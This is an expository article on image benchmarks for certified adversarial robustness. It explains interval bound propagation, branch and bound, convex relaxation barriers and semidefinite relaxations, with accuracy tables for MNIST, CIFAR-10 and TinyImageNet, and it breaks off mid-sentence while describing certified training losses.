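# Image Benchmarks for Certified Adversarial Defences and the Cases They Leave Unsolved

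## Certified accuracy and the ways an image can fail to be certified

An image classifier is a neural network that uses a picture's brightness values to compute a score for each class, such as "cat" or "truck", and predicts the class with the highest score. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that a small, carefully chosen change to the picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can cause a wrong prediction. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and a program that searches for one is called an attack. A common defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered by an attack. The resulting networks withstand the attacks researchers have tried. But attacks are heuristic searches, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, and can miss adversarial examples.

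A certified defence provides a proof that no change to a given picture, up to a stated size, can alter the network's prediction. Researchers compare such defences by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof exists. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a good score at one of the usual settings is about 65%. Of the other 35%, the network misclassifies some images, an attack succeeds on others, and for the rest nobody knows whether a successful attack exists. A new certification method can help with some of these cases but not others, so it is useful to distinguish them.

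### What a certificate states

Take a test image x whose correct class is y, and write s(x, i) for the network's score for class i. The perturbation set contains every image x′ that differs from x by at most ε, the perturbation radius. Measuring the difference requires a norm, and two are in common use. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change: the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The network is locally robust at x if the correct class stays ahead of every other class throughout the perturbation set:

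min [ s(x′, y) − s(x′, i) ] > 0, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and all classes i ≠ y

The difference in brackets is the margin. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that computing its minimum exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every network. A verifier, a program that tries to prove the property or find a counterexample, therefore usually computes a lower bound on the smallest margin. If the lower bound is positive, the property is proved. If it is negative, the true minimum may still lie on either side of zero. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) calls such a case "undecided".

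A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if it would decide every instance given unlimited time. An instance is one network, one image, one perturbation set and one time limit. Incomplete verifiers trade completeness for speed, so they may leave some instances undecided.

Benchmarks usually fix ε in advance and count the images that pass. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) measures how far each image's certificate reaches, using a grid of ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 16/255 and recording the largest radius at which the lower bounds against all other classes remain positive.

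Certified accuracy requires predictions to be correct as well as robust, since a network that always answers "cat" is perfectly robust. For a small CIFAR-10 network in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), the certifier proved the prediction constant on 46.12% of test images, but only 35.95% of test images had predictions that were both constant and correct. On about one image in ten, the prediction was therefore provably constant but wrong. Those figures assume exact arithmetic. When the bounds also cover the rounding errors of real hardware, the 35.95% drops to at most 27.52%. A certifier that is sound in exact arithmetic can thus certify images without proving anything about the program that actually runs.

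### How the proofs work

Li, Xie and Li drew up a taxonomy of certification methods in *SoK* (2020), a survey that benchmarks more than 20 approaches. Three families matter for the image benchmarks:

- Bound propagation carries the whole perturbation set through the network layer by layer, keeping limits on what each value can become. Branch and bound then splits the instances that those limits leave open into smaller ones.
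- Lipschitz methods cap how much the scores can change per unit change in the input, so that a large enough margin at x must stay positive across the whole ball.
- Randomized smoothing classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the image. A clear majority guarantees a radius, and the guarantee holds with a stated probability; without one the classifier abstains.

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest form of bound propagation, uses only arithmetic on lower and upper limits. Suppose a layer computes Wx + b and its inputs lie in a box with midpoint c and half-width δ. The outputs then lie in a box with midpoint Wc + b and half-width |W|δ, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU, the usual activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so IBP applies it to both ends of each interval.

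Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, a library and benchmark for certified training, work this through for the toy network y = 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2) with both inputs in [−1, 1]:

1. The sum x1 + x2 lies in [−2, 2].
2. Its ReLU lies in [0, 2].
3. The output y lies in [0, 2], which proves that y never falls below zero.

The output y can be read as the margin of the correct class over its only rival, and the input box as the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε = 1 around the image (0, 0). The lower bound is 0, and the network reaches it at the corner (1, 1), where the two classes tie. Whether the image is certified depends on ε. At ε = 0.9, the same steps give a lower bound of 0.2, so the image is certified. At ε = 1.1, the corner (1.1, 1.1) has a margin of −0.2, so it is an adversarial example.

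Intervals are exact here, but often they are not. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, consider the larger of two numbers, written as max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). If a and b both lie in [0, 1], interval arithmetic bounds a − b by [−1, 1], its ReLU by [0, 1], and the sum by [0, 2], although the true maximum never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic does not account for the fact that b and ReLU(a − b) cannot both equal 1. In a deep network, this kind of slack accumulates from layer to layer.

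Branch and bound removes the slack by treating cases separately. The ReLU in this example is an unstable neuron, meaning that it is active for some permitted inputs and inactive for others. If a ≥ b, the network computes b + (a − b), which is a. If a ≤ b, it computes b. Either way the output is at most 1, and a verifier that carries linear formulas instead of intervals finds this immediately. The drawback is the number of cases, which can double with each further unstable neuron. CNN7, the seven-layer convolutional network on which most certified training methods are compared, has over 10 million parameters.

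### The datasets and their radii

Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in these benchmarks, so an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 allows each value to change by up to two of the 255 brightness steps. The larger radius used for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is 0.3, or about 76 steps. TinyImageNet is a cut-down version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some researchers also shrink ImageNet itself to 64 × 64 pixels.

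| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Test images | Usual norm and radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 10,000 | ℓ∞: 0.1, 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 10,000 | ℓ∞: 2/255, 8/255; ℓ2: 0.141, 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32, colour | 100 | 10,000 | ℓ2: 0.141 |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 200 | 10,000 | ℓ∞: 1/255 |
| ImageNet, downscaled | 64 × 64, colour | 1,000 | 50,000 | ℓ∞: 1/255 |
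| ImageNet | usually 224 × 224, colour | 1,000 | 50,000 | ℓ2: 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 |

For TinyImageNet and both forms of ImageNet, the "test images" are the official validation set. The ℓ∞ settings are nearly fixed by convention, but the ℓ2 radii vary more between papers. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 results at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, while *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) includes 0.75 and 2.0 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on ImageNet. The radius 0.141 is 36/255.

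The radii in the last column are measured in two different norms, so 1.0 in one cannot be read as a far stronger guarantee than 2/255 in the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. At a corner of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, each value has changed by 2/255, or about 0.0078. The ℓ2 length of that change is √3,072 × 2/255, or about 0.43. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.25 therefore does not cover the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, even though 0.25 is about thirty times as large as 2/255.

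The ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255 does not cover the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.25 either. An ℓ2 perturbation of that size can change a single pixel value by about 64 brightness steps, while the ℓ∞ certificate allows only two. Neither ball contains the other, and each certificate implies only a weak guarantee in the other norm. The ℓ2 certificate at 0.25 implies an ℓ∞ certificate at 0.25/√3,072, or about 1.15/255, and the ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255 implies an ℓ2 certificate at only 2/255.

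The conversion also depends on the size of the image. The corner distance is ε times the square root of the number of values, which gives 8.4 for MNIST at radius 0.3 and about 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For TinyImageNet at 1/255 it is 0.43, the same as for the smaller CIFAR-10 setting, because the radius is half as large but each image has four times as many values.

Methods tend to do well in only one norm. In an appendix to *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues explain that bound propagation does poorly with ℓ2 because a box that encloses an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 must allow every pixel its full range from 0 to 1, which leaves no useful bound. They also compare their own ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10 with those of a recent smoothing method. At 2/255, smoothing reached 51.98% certified accuracy with its best noise level, against 64.41% for the best bound-propagation method in the comparison. At 8/255, the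 figures were 14.57% and 35.41%. They call the comparison preliminary, and it covers only one smoothing method on one dataset, but it is still a good reason not to rank methods from different families by scores measured in each family's own norm.

### Four parts of a test set

Three accuracies together tell much more than certified accuracy alone. Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which the attacks tried found no successful perturbation. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proved robustness within the radius. With a sound verifier, certified accuracy can never exceed adversarial accuracy, since no attack can succeed on an image with a valid proof. Adversarial accuracy in turn cannot exceed natural accuracy. Subtraction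 then sorts every test image into one of four parts:

- misclassified = 100% − natural accuracy
- attackable = natural accuracy − adversarial accuracy
- unresolved = adversarial accuracy − certified accuracy
- certified = certified accuracy

An attackable image is one that the network classifies correctly until someone perturbs it. An unresolved image is one for which no one has found a proof or a successful attack. The arithmetic works only if all three numbers come from the same network, radius and images, which can't be assumed. De Palma and colleagues, for instance, measured adversarial accuracy in one experiment on only the first 1,000 test images.

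Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report all three accuracies for CNN7 networks at the five standard ℓ∞ settings. Their method trains a network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" while also keeping its interval bounds tight. At CIFAR-10 with radius 2/255 it reached a natural accuracy of 79.21%, an adversarial accuracy of 68.39% and a certified accuracy of 65.08%. The same subtraction at every setting gives the following split, in per cent of the test set:

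| Setting | Misclassified | Attackable | Unresolved | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15 | 4.21 | 0.66 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 20.79 | 10.82 | 3.31 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.31 | 17.00 | 0.85 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 59.94 | 8.92 | 2.95 | 28.19 |

The values in the unresolved column are all small. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, nearly two thirds of the images lack a certificate, yet a perfect verifier with unlimited time could add at most 0.85 points to this network's certified accuracy. The other uncertified images are ones that the network misclassifies, either as given or under attack. A better verifier might still help indirectly, by making it practical to train networks that today's verifiers cannot handle.

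On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher had a natural accuracy of 88.67% and an adversarial accuracy of 72.41%, both better than its student's. But its certified accuracy was close to zero, so nearly all of that 72.41% was unresolved. The near-zero estimate is based on only the first ten images, none of which the verifier certified within 1,000 seconds each. Ten failures in a row would not be very surprising even if the true rate were 20%, but they do rule out anything near the student's 65%.

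Two of the boundaries in the split depend on the tools used. A stronger attack can move images from unresolved to attackable. Melis and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. For certified networks, *CTBENCH* instead combines a gradient-based attack with the counterexample search of a branch-and-bound verifier, and reports that this combination is slightly stronger on such networks. Some of the 3.31% above may therefore be attackable.

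A stronger verifier moves images from unresolved to certified, and the effect can be large. De Palma and colleagues ran three verifiers of increasing strength on a single CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. Interval bounds alone certified 0% of the test images. Adding CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses linear bounds, raised the figure to 51.35%, and branch and bound raised it to 63.24%. Certified accuracy therefore always depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as the network.

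### Three meanings of "cannot solve"

A paper's statement that a method cannot solve a case may describe any of three situations, which need different remedies.

An image may fail to be certified because the network is not robust at that image. This is true of every misclassified image and every image that can be attacked successfully. No sound verifier can certify these images, because the statement it would have to prove is false. Only a different network could be certified on them, which means changing the training method, architecture or data.

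A complete verifier can also run out of time on an image for which the property holds. It would eventually reach an answer, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, and a typical benchmark stops after 1,000 seconds per image. Kaulen and colleagues note that despite years of faster algorithms, hard instances often remain unsolved within reasonable computing budgets. More hardware, a better splitting order or tighter bounds can each solve such a case. Finding a counterexample can also solve it, since a timeout leaves open whether an adversarial example exists.

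The remaining possibility is that the method could not prove the property however much computation it used. This happens with incomplete verifiers, of which convex relaxations are the standard example. A convex relaxation replaces the set of values a layer can produce with a larger convex set, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The larger set is easy to optimise over, but it includes points that the network never produces.

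Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give a worked example with two inputs in [−1, 1]. The first layer computes

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5) and u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5),

and the rest of the network outputs |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The true minimum of the output is 1. To see what a relaxation makes of it, note that the input (−1, −1) leads to the pair (2, 0) and the input (−1, 1) to the pair (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both pairs also contains their midpoint (1, 1). No input produces that midpoint, but at that point the output would be 0. A relaxation that works one layer at a time cannot exclude the midpoint later on, so the best lower bound it can prove is 0. If the output were a margin, the network would be robust with room to spare and the method would never establish it.

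This holds even for the tightest possible layer-by-layer relaxation, which treats all neurons in a layer jointly. The paper proves that the gap between the true minimum and the provable bound can be arbitrarily large, depending on the network, and that relaxing any fixed number of layers together does not remove the problem. Baader and colleagues had earlier found a similar barrier for relaxations that treat each neuron separately, which cannot give exact bounds for any finite ReLU network that computes max(a, b).

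Neither theorem establishes how often this happens on real test images. A verifier needs only the sign of the smallest margin, so an inexact lower bound is enough if it is above zero. The barrier also applies only when the relaxation is used on its own. In the example, cutting the input square along x2 = 0 and relaxing each half separately removes the point (1, 1) from both convex sets. This raises the provable bound from 0 to 2/3, which is enough to determine the sign. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that dividing the input region into suitable convex pieces restores completeness in general, and splitting unstable neurons serves the same purpose in branch and bound.

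The reason an image stays unresolved depends on the verification method. With branch and bound, the cause is the time limit or an undiscovered attack. A method that computes a single bound and stops, such as plain interval propagation or a Lipschitz certificate, may fail to certify a robust image, and more computing time would not help.

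## MNIST and the robust networks that cannot be certified

A CNN7 trained on MNIST without regard to robustness classifies 99.50% of the test digits correctly. Certified training loses little of that accuracy. *CTBENCH*, by Mao and colleagues, reports proofs of robustness for 98.52% of the digits at radius 0.1 and 93.95% at radius 0.3. Adversarially trained networks withstand attacks on about as many digits, but verifiers can certify almost none of these.

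### Certified accuracy at radii 0.1 and 0.3

A radius of 0.3 lets every pixel change by nearly a third of the range from black to white. MNIST's classes are far enough apart to allow such large changes. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) puts the ℓ∞ distance from a training digit to the nearest digit of another class at about 0.737, compared with 0.212 for CIFAR-10. Balls of radius 0.3 around MNIST training digits of different classes therefore do not overlap, so the training data do not rule out a perfect score.

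In 2018, Wong and Kolter trained networks directly against a bound from linear programming. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested small networks of this type with an exact solver, which proved 85.55% of the MNIST test digits robust at radius 0.1 but only 40.15% at 0.3. The survey by Li, Xie and Li gave 89% as the best result at 0.3. Interval bound propagation then brought most of the remaining progress. Shi and colleagues used it in 2021 to reach 97.95% at 0.1 and 93.10% at 0.3.

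Work since then has added less than one percentage point. Both of the best *CTBENCH* results come from TAPS, a training method that uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. A later method by Melis and colleagues is ahead by one test image at radius 0.1 and by three at 0.3.

At radius 0.3 the TAPS network has a natural accuracy of 98.56% and an adversarial accuracy of 94.66%. It therefore misclassifies 144 of the 10,000 test digits, and attacks succeed on another 390. Of the rest, 9,395 are certified and 71 are unresolved, so a perfect verifier could certify at most 71 more.

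Mao and colleagues also counted how many of six certified training methods succeed on each digit. At radius 0.3, all six networks have a certificate for 9,180 digits and none has one for 452. The methods differ on only the remaining 368 digits, and the best method certifies 31 more digits than the worst. If the networks failed independently, the expected number of digits without any certificate would be zero.

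A lead of a few digits is weak evidence for a new training method, especially because researchers in this field commonly tune their training settings on the test set, as Kaulen and colleagues point out. Certifying a good share of the 452 digits would be more interesting, because six methods have failed to certify them.

### Robust against attacks, but without a proof

*CTBENCH* includes two kinds of adversarial training, PGD and a newer variant called EDAC. PGD training uses projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the network's error. The table gives the adversarial accuracy, in per cent, of ten CNN7 networks trained with these methods. The benchmark lists the certified accuracy of all ten as approximately zero.

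| Setting | PGD training | EDAC training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97 | 98.95 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83 | 95.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41 | 72.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.93 | 42.48 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16 | 33.16 |

Each zero is again an estimate from the first ten test images, none of which the verifier certified within 1,000 seconds. Ten images are stronger evidence in some rows than in others. On MNIST at radius 0.1, attacks fail on 99% of the digits, so all ten were probably robust or close to it. On TinyImageNet, the network misclassifies two thirds of the images, either as given or under attack, so only about three of the ten could have been certified.

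The near-zero results that Melis and colleagues report for their teacher networks provide little independent evidence, because the MNIST teachers match the PGD networks in *CTBENCH* to the last decimal in both natural and adversarial accuracy.

Even so, none of the hundred attempts succeeded, so current verifiers almost certainly do very badly on these networks. The networks are therefore a much harder test for a verifier than the certified ones. On the PGD network at radius 0.3, up to 9,383 digits are open, compared with 71 on the TAPS network.

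### The triangle relaxation

The difficulty starts with single neurons. Take a ReLU with input z and output r, and suppose that the verifier has shown z to lie between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the neuron copies its input. If u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. A linear formula describes either case exactly. An unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, has a graph with a kink in it, and a bent line is not a convex set. The triangle relaxation, which Ehlers proposed in 2017, replaces the graph with the smallest convex set that contains it:

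r ≥ 0,  r ≥ z,  r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its area is −l·u/2, so doubling both l and u makes it four times as large. Larger perturbation radii widen the range of z, so they loosen the relaxation quickly.

A small example shows what this costs. Let s be a value inside the network that can lie anywhere in [−1, 1], and let the margin of the correct class be

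m(s) = 0.3 + ReLU(s + 0.2) − ReLU(s)

The network is robust, since s + 0.2 is always larger than s, so the first ReLU is never smaller than the second and the margin never falls below 0.3. A verifier has to discover this from its bounds:

1. Interval arithmetic puts ReLU(s + 0.2) in [0, 1.2] and ReLU(s) in [0, 1]. The lower bound on the margin is 0.3 + 0 − 1 = −0.7.
2. The triangle relaxation allows ReLU(s + 0.2) to be as low as max(0, s + 0.2) and ReLU(s) to be as high as (s + 1)/2. The worst case is at s = −0.2, where the bound is 0.3 + 0 − 0.4 = −0.1.
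3. Splitting at s = 0 gives two easier problems. For s in [−1, 0], ReLU(s) is zero, so the margin is at least 0.3. For s in [0, 1], both neurons are active and the margin is 0.3 + (s + 0.2) − s = 0.5.

The triangle bound fails because it treats the two neurons separately. At s = −0.2 it allows ReLU(s) to be 0.4, although the true value is 0. After the split, the linear formulas are enough to certify both halves. Interval arithmetic would still fail on the second half, where it gives 0.3 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.5.

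### How the number of splits grows

One split is cheap, but a network can contain many such pairs of neurons. Suppose the margin adds up k differences of the same form, each with its own value sᵢ in [−1, 1]:

M = 0.3 + Σ [ReLU(sᵢ + 0.2) − ReLU(sᵢ)], for i = 1 to k

The true minimum is still 0.3. In the triangle relaxation, each difference that the verifier has not yet split can contribute −0.4. One that it has split contributes at most 0.2. After splits on j of the k differences, the lower bound is therefore at most

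0.3 + 0.2j − 0.4(k − j)

For k = 30, this is positive only when j is 20 or more. Every region must go through at least 20 splits before the verifier can close it, so a network with 60 ReLUs requires at least 2²⁰ regions, more than a million. For k = 60, the minimum is 2⁴⁰, about a trillion. To finish within 1,000 seconds, a verifier would have to process about a billion regions per second.

A verifier could verify this toy network by minimising each difference separately, because the differences share no inputs. In an image classifier, all neurons depend on the same pixels, so the problem cannot be split up as easily.

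Certified training avoids the explosion by producing networks with few unstable neurons. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable neurons by feeding 50 randomly perturbed copies of each image through a network and recording which neurons switched between active and inactive. Adversarial training produced a smaller share than ordinary training, and certified training produced a much smaller share still. At radius 0.1 on MNIST, the network trained with interval bounds had about a third as many unstable neurons as the EDAC network.

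### The convex relaxation barrier

One could try to compute better bounds before splitting further. Many fast verifiers of the late 2010s relaxed each neuron separately and differed mainly in how closely they approximated the full triangle relaxation. Salman and colleagues unified them in one framework and proved that none can give a better bound than the triangle relaxation with the tightest possible limits l and u for every neuron. They called this the convex relaxation barrier.

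The result also covers dual methods, in which the verifier sets a penalty for violating each of the network's equations, and every choice of penalties yields a valid lower bound. The paper proves that dual methods starting from the original ReLUs have the same best bound as those starting from the triangles, although using the original ReLUs would seem to give a tighter one.

To find out how much the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues computed the optimal triangle bounds exactly. They solved two linear programs for every neuron, one for l and one for u, and then one more for each rival class. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. For comparison, they also ran Wong and Kolter's fast approximation and an exact solver with a limit of one hour per image. The table shows their MNIST error rates converted to accuracies, in per cent. The fully connected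 networks in the table have either one hidden layer of 500 neurons or two of 100 each.

| Training and hidden neurons | Radius | No counterexample found | Certified, exact solver | Certified, optimal triangle | Certified, fast approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 500 | 0.1 | 85.64 | 69.19 | 39.86 | 32.50 |
| Adversarial, 100 + 100 | 0.1 | 83.75 | 65.63 | 38.41 | 28.66 |
| Ordinary, 100 + 100 | 0.03 | 79.57 | 51.33 | 34.30 | 24.15 |
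| Certified, 100 + 100 | 0.1 | 85.55 | 85.55 | 82.76 | 81.68 |
| Certified, 100 + 100 | 0.3 | 40.15 | 40.15 | 39.83 | 33.15 |

In the second row, the exact solver proved 65.63% of the digits robust, while the optimal triangle bounds proved 38.41%. So for at least 27% of the test digits, the network is robust but no verifier that relaxes neurons one at a time can prove it. The optimal bounds took years of computing and improved on the fast approximation by only about ten points.

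In the same row, most of the digits have a proof for an adversarially trained network with 200 hidden neurons, so adversarial training alone does not explain the near-zero results for CNN7. But even at that size, 18% of the digits remained undecided after an hour per image, and CNN7 is far larger.

The barrier hardly matters for the networks with certified training. The exact solver decided every digit in time, and the triangle bounds came within three points of its result. Salman and colleagues note that the barrier need not stop certified training, which can look for networks on which loose bounds happen to be accurate. But the barrier does restrict the choice of network, and at the time this hurt accuracy. The certified network at radius 0.3 misclassified 39% of the unmodified digits.

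A second experiment used ten images per dataset to measure the largest radius each method could certify. For the MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, attacks first succeeded at a radius 1.5 to 5 times as large as the one the triangle bounds could certify. For CIFAR-10, the factor was between 1.5 and 2. The true limit lies between the certified radius and the radius at which attacks succeeded, so part of the gap may be due to attacks that missed a closer adversarial example.

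### Constraints on several neurons at once

In the example above, one extra inequality would have been enough. Let a = ReLU(s + 0.2) and b = ReLU(s). Then b ≤ a for every s, and a verifier given this inequality gets m = 0.3 + a − b ≥ 0.3 without splitting anything. The network with 30 such pairs would need 30 inequalities instead of a million regions.

An inequality of this kind is a multi-neuron constraint because it links the outputs of different neurons. It is also a cutting plane, an inequality that holds for all values the network can compute but removes some of the impossible points in the relaxation. Huan Zhang and colleagues worked out in 2022 how to include general cutting planes in bound propagation. The hard part is finding useful ones, because a layer with 1,000 unstable neurons has 499,500 pairs, and constraints on most of them barely tighten the bound on the margin.

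*CTBENCH* has already tried multi-neuron constraints on the hard case. Its verifier, MN-BaB, combines them with branch and bound. MN-BaB can handle CNN7 networks that have had certified training, but it failed on all the adversarially trained ones within 1,000 seconds. The theorem of Mao, Zhang and Vechev also shows that, without splitting, even constraints on a whole layer at once cannot always give the exact minimum.

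Another option is to keep treating neurons separately but describe each one more accurately. The triangle treats a ReLU as a function of one number, the weighted sum z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives a tighter single-neuron relaxation that overcomes the barrier. On a public set of test networks, its fast algorithm certified more images than the best possible method limited by the barrier could.

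### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations link all the neurons together, so nobody has to choose pairs. As *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) sets out, three conditions describe a ReLU exactly:

r ≥ 0,  r ≥ z,  r(r − z) = 0

The last condition forces r to equal either 0 or z. It contains products of unknowns, which makes the problem non-convex. The relaxation therefore puts the number 1, all the inputs and all the neuron outputs into one vector v, and treats the matrix P = vvᵀ, which holds the product of every pair of entries, as the unknown. All the conditions are then linear in P, except the requirement that P equal vvᵀ for some vector v. The relaxation replaces this requirement with the weaker one that P be positive semidefinite, meaning that qᵀPq ≥ 0 for every vector q.

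This gives much better bounds but takes a great deal of computation. An MNIST network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons needs a matrix with 1,285 rows and about 826,000 distinct entries. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) tested several relaxations at radius 0.1 on a network of this size, trained with a penalty based on a semidefinite bound. Linear programming with triangles certified 12.31% of the images and the semidefinite relaxation 86.15%, close to the 90.00% that withstood an attack. But the semidefinite relaxation took 329 minutes per image on a six-core processor, so the full MNIST test set would take more than six years.

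The 12.31% figure is not very stable. *Cascading Robustness Verification*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reports 42% for linear programming on what appears to be the same network and radius. It reports 88% for a network of the same architecture whose training targeted the linear bound. A comparison of verifiers on one network therefore depends heavily on which verifier the training favoured.

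Much of the computation comes from the condition on the whole matrix. Maleki and colleagues replace it with conditions on selected 2 × 2 blocks. Each block requires η² ≤ ξζ, where ξ and ζ stand for the squares of two values and η for their product. A solver for second-order cone programs, a class between linear and semidefinite programs, can handle these conditions. In its standard setting, the method keeps at most 32 products per hidden layer, picking those that seem to influence the margin most. On the 500-neuron network it certified 52.31% of the images, taking 0.31 minutes per image, about a thousandth of the semidefinite running time.

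A cascade can save time by running the faster relaxations first for each rival class, and the semidefinite one only if they fail. The fastest version still certified the full 86.15% and cut the average time to 45 minutes per image. At that rate, the whole test set would still take about ten months.

The second-order cone method also runs on convolutional networks. The largest in the paper's tests had about 1.05 million parameters, roughly a tenth of the size of CNN7. On certified MNIST networks, its results were mostly within two points of those of α,β-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound verifier. For two networks trained at radius 0.1 and tested at 0.15, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory, while the relaxation finished and certified 8.00% and 7.33% of the images. About a third of the images withstood an attack, and most of these remained uncertified. α,β-CROWN had modest computing resources in this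 comparison, with 120 seconds for each property on an older graphics card with 12 GiB of memory.

### Doubly non-negative relaxations

The semidefinite relaxation still omits a simple constraint. The input z of each ReLU is the difference of two non-negative numbers, the output r and the remainder r − z. The matrix of their products therefore has no negative entries, but a positive semidefinite matrix can have them. Requiring every entry to be non-negative as well gives the doubly non-negative relaxation, which is at least as tight. The idea goes back to Brown and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that a still stricter condition on the matrix makes the formulation exact, though also NP-hard to solve.

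In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the computation needed for the doubly non-negative relaxation. They write the matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has two columns, so the number of unknowns grows in proportion to the number of neurons instead of its square. The new problem is no longer convex, so a solver can get stuck in a local minimum that lies above the relaxation's true minimum. Such a value is not a valid lower bound, and using it could lead to a false property being accepted as proven. The method therefore includes a separate check that the solver has found the global minimum.

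The bounds are very good on the paper's networks, which have random weights and two inputs. In the basic test, which uses a single hidden layer of ten neurons, the method matched the exact minimum in 95% of cases. Across all configurations, the relaxation was exact in all but two instances, and the two-column version found its global minimum in 84% to 100% of cases.

The relaxation is hard to scale. Solving it directly ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons each. The two-column version avoids the memory problem, but checking that it has reached the global minimum requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original. Zhang and colleagues leave a faster check to future work. They tested no image classifiers, and they say it is an open question whether the relaxation stays exact on larger, trained networks.

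## CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255: how tuning changes the ranking

At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the survey by Li, Xie and Li gave 51% as the best certified accuracy. Published results now reach about 65%. In between, researchers introduced a series of certified training methods and reported that most of them improved on earlier ones. In two large comparisons, researchers have since retuned these methods on more equal terms. They found that earlier papers had undertuned the older methods, and that which method is best depends partly on how much weight natural accuracy is given.

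### The training losses

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a training image. The usual choice is cross-entropy. If mᵢ is the margin of the correct class over class i, the loss is

L(m) = log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)), summed over all classes i ≠ y

Large positive margins bring the loss close to zero. A robust network needs a small loss even at the worst image in the perturbation set. Finding that image is as hard as verification, so every method approximates the worst-case loss. An attack gives the adversarial loss, L_adv, which may be too low. A verifier's lower bounds on the margins give a loss that may be too high. When these are interval bounds, the result is called the interval loss, L_IBP.

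IBP training minimises the interval loss. Gowal and colleagues, who made the method practical in 2018, had to introduce it gradually. During a ramp-up phase the radius grows from zero to its final value, while the loss

κ·L_nat + (1 − κ)·L_IBP

shifts from the natural loss L_nat, computed on the unmodified image, towards the interval loss. In 2021 Shi and colleagues shortened the ramp-up with a better initialisation and a penalty on bounds that grow too fast.

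CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and the tighter linear bounds of CROWN for the final scores. Some versions blend in the plain interval loss as training goes on. Surprisingly, training on tighter bounds often gives worse networks. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to the loss, which can jump or change sharply when the weights change slightly.

IBP has a different drawback because it penalises a network for loose bounds even where the network is robust, and the weights that keep intervals tight tend to reduce natural accuracy. The newer methods therefore use losses that can be lower than the true worst-case loss. The certificates remain valid because a sound verifier checks the trained network.

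SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs an attack and then computes interval bounds only on a small box around the image the attack finds. The box has radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1, and lies inside the full perturbation set. At 2/255, SABR also shrinks the intervals after each ReLU by a constant factor.

TAPS splits the network in two. It uses interval bounds to propagate the perturbation set through the first part, which gives a box of possible intermediate values. An attack then searches this box for the values that most worsen the second part's output. The errors partly cancel because the intervals overestimate the worst case and the attack underestimates it. TAPS is slow because it runs a separate attack for every class. In *CTBENCH*, it took about 31 hours to train at this setting, compared with 7 for SABR. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box instead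 of the full perturbation set.

MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues, simply mixes the two losses:

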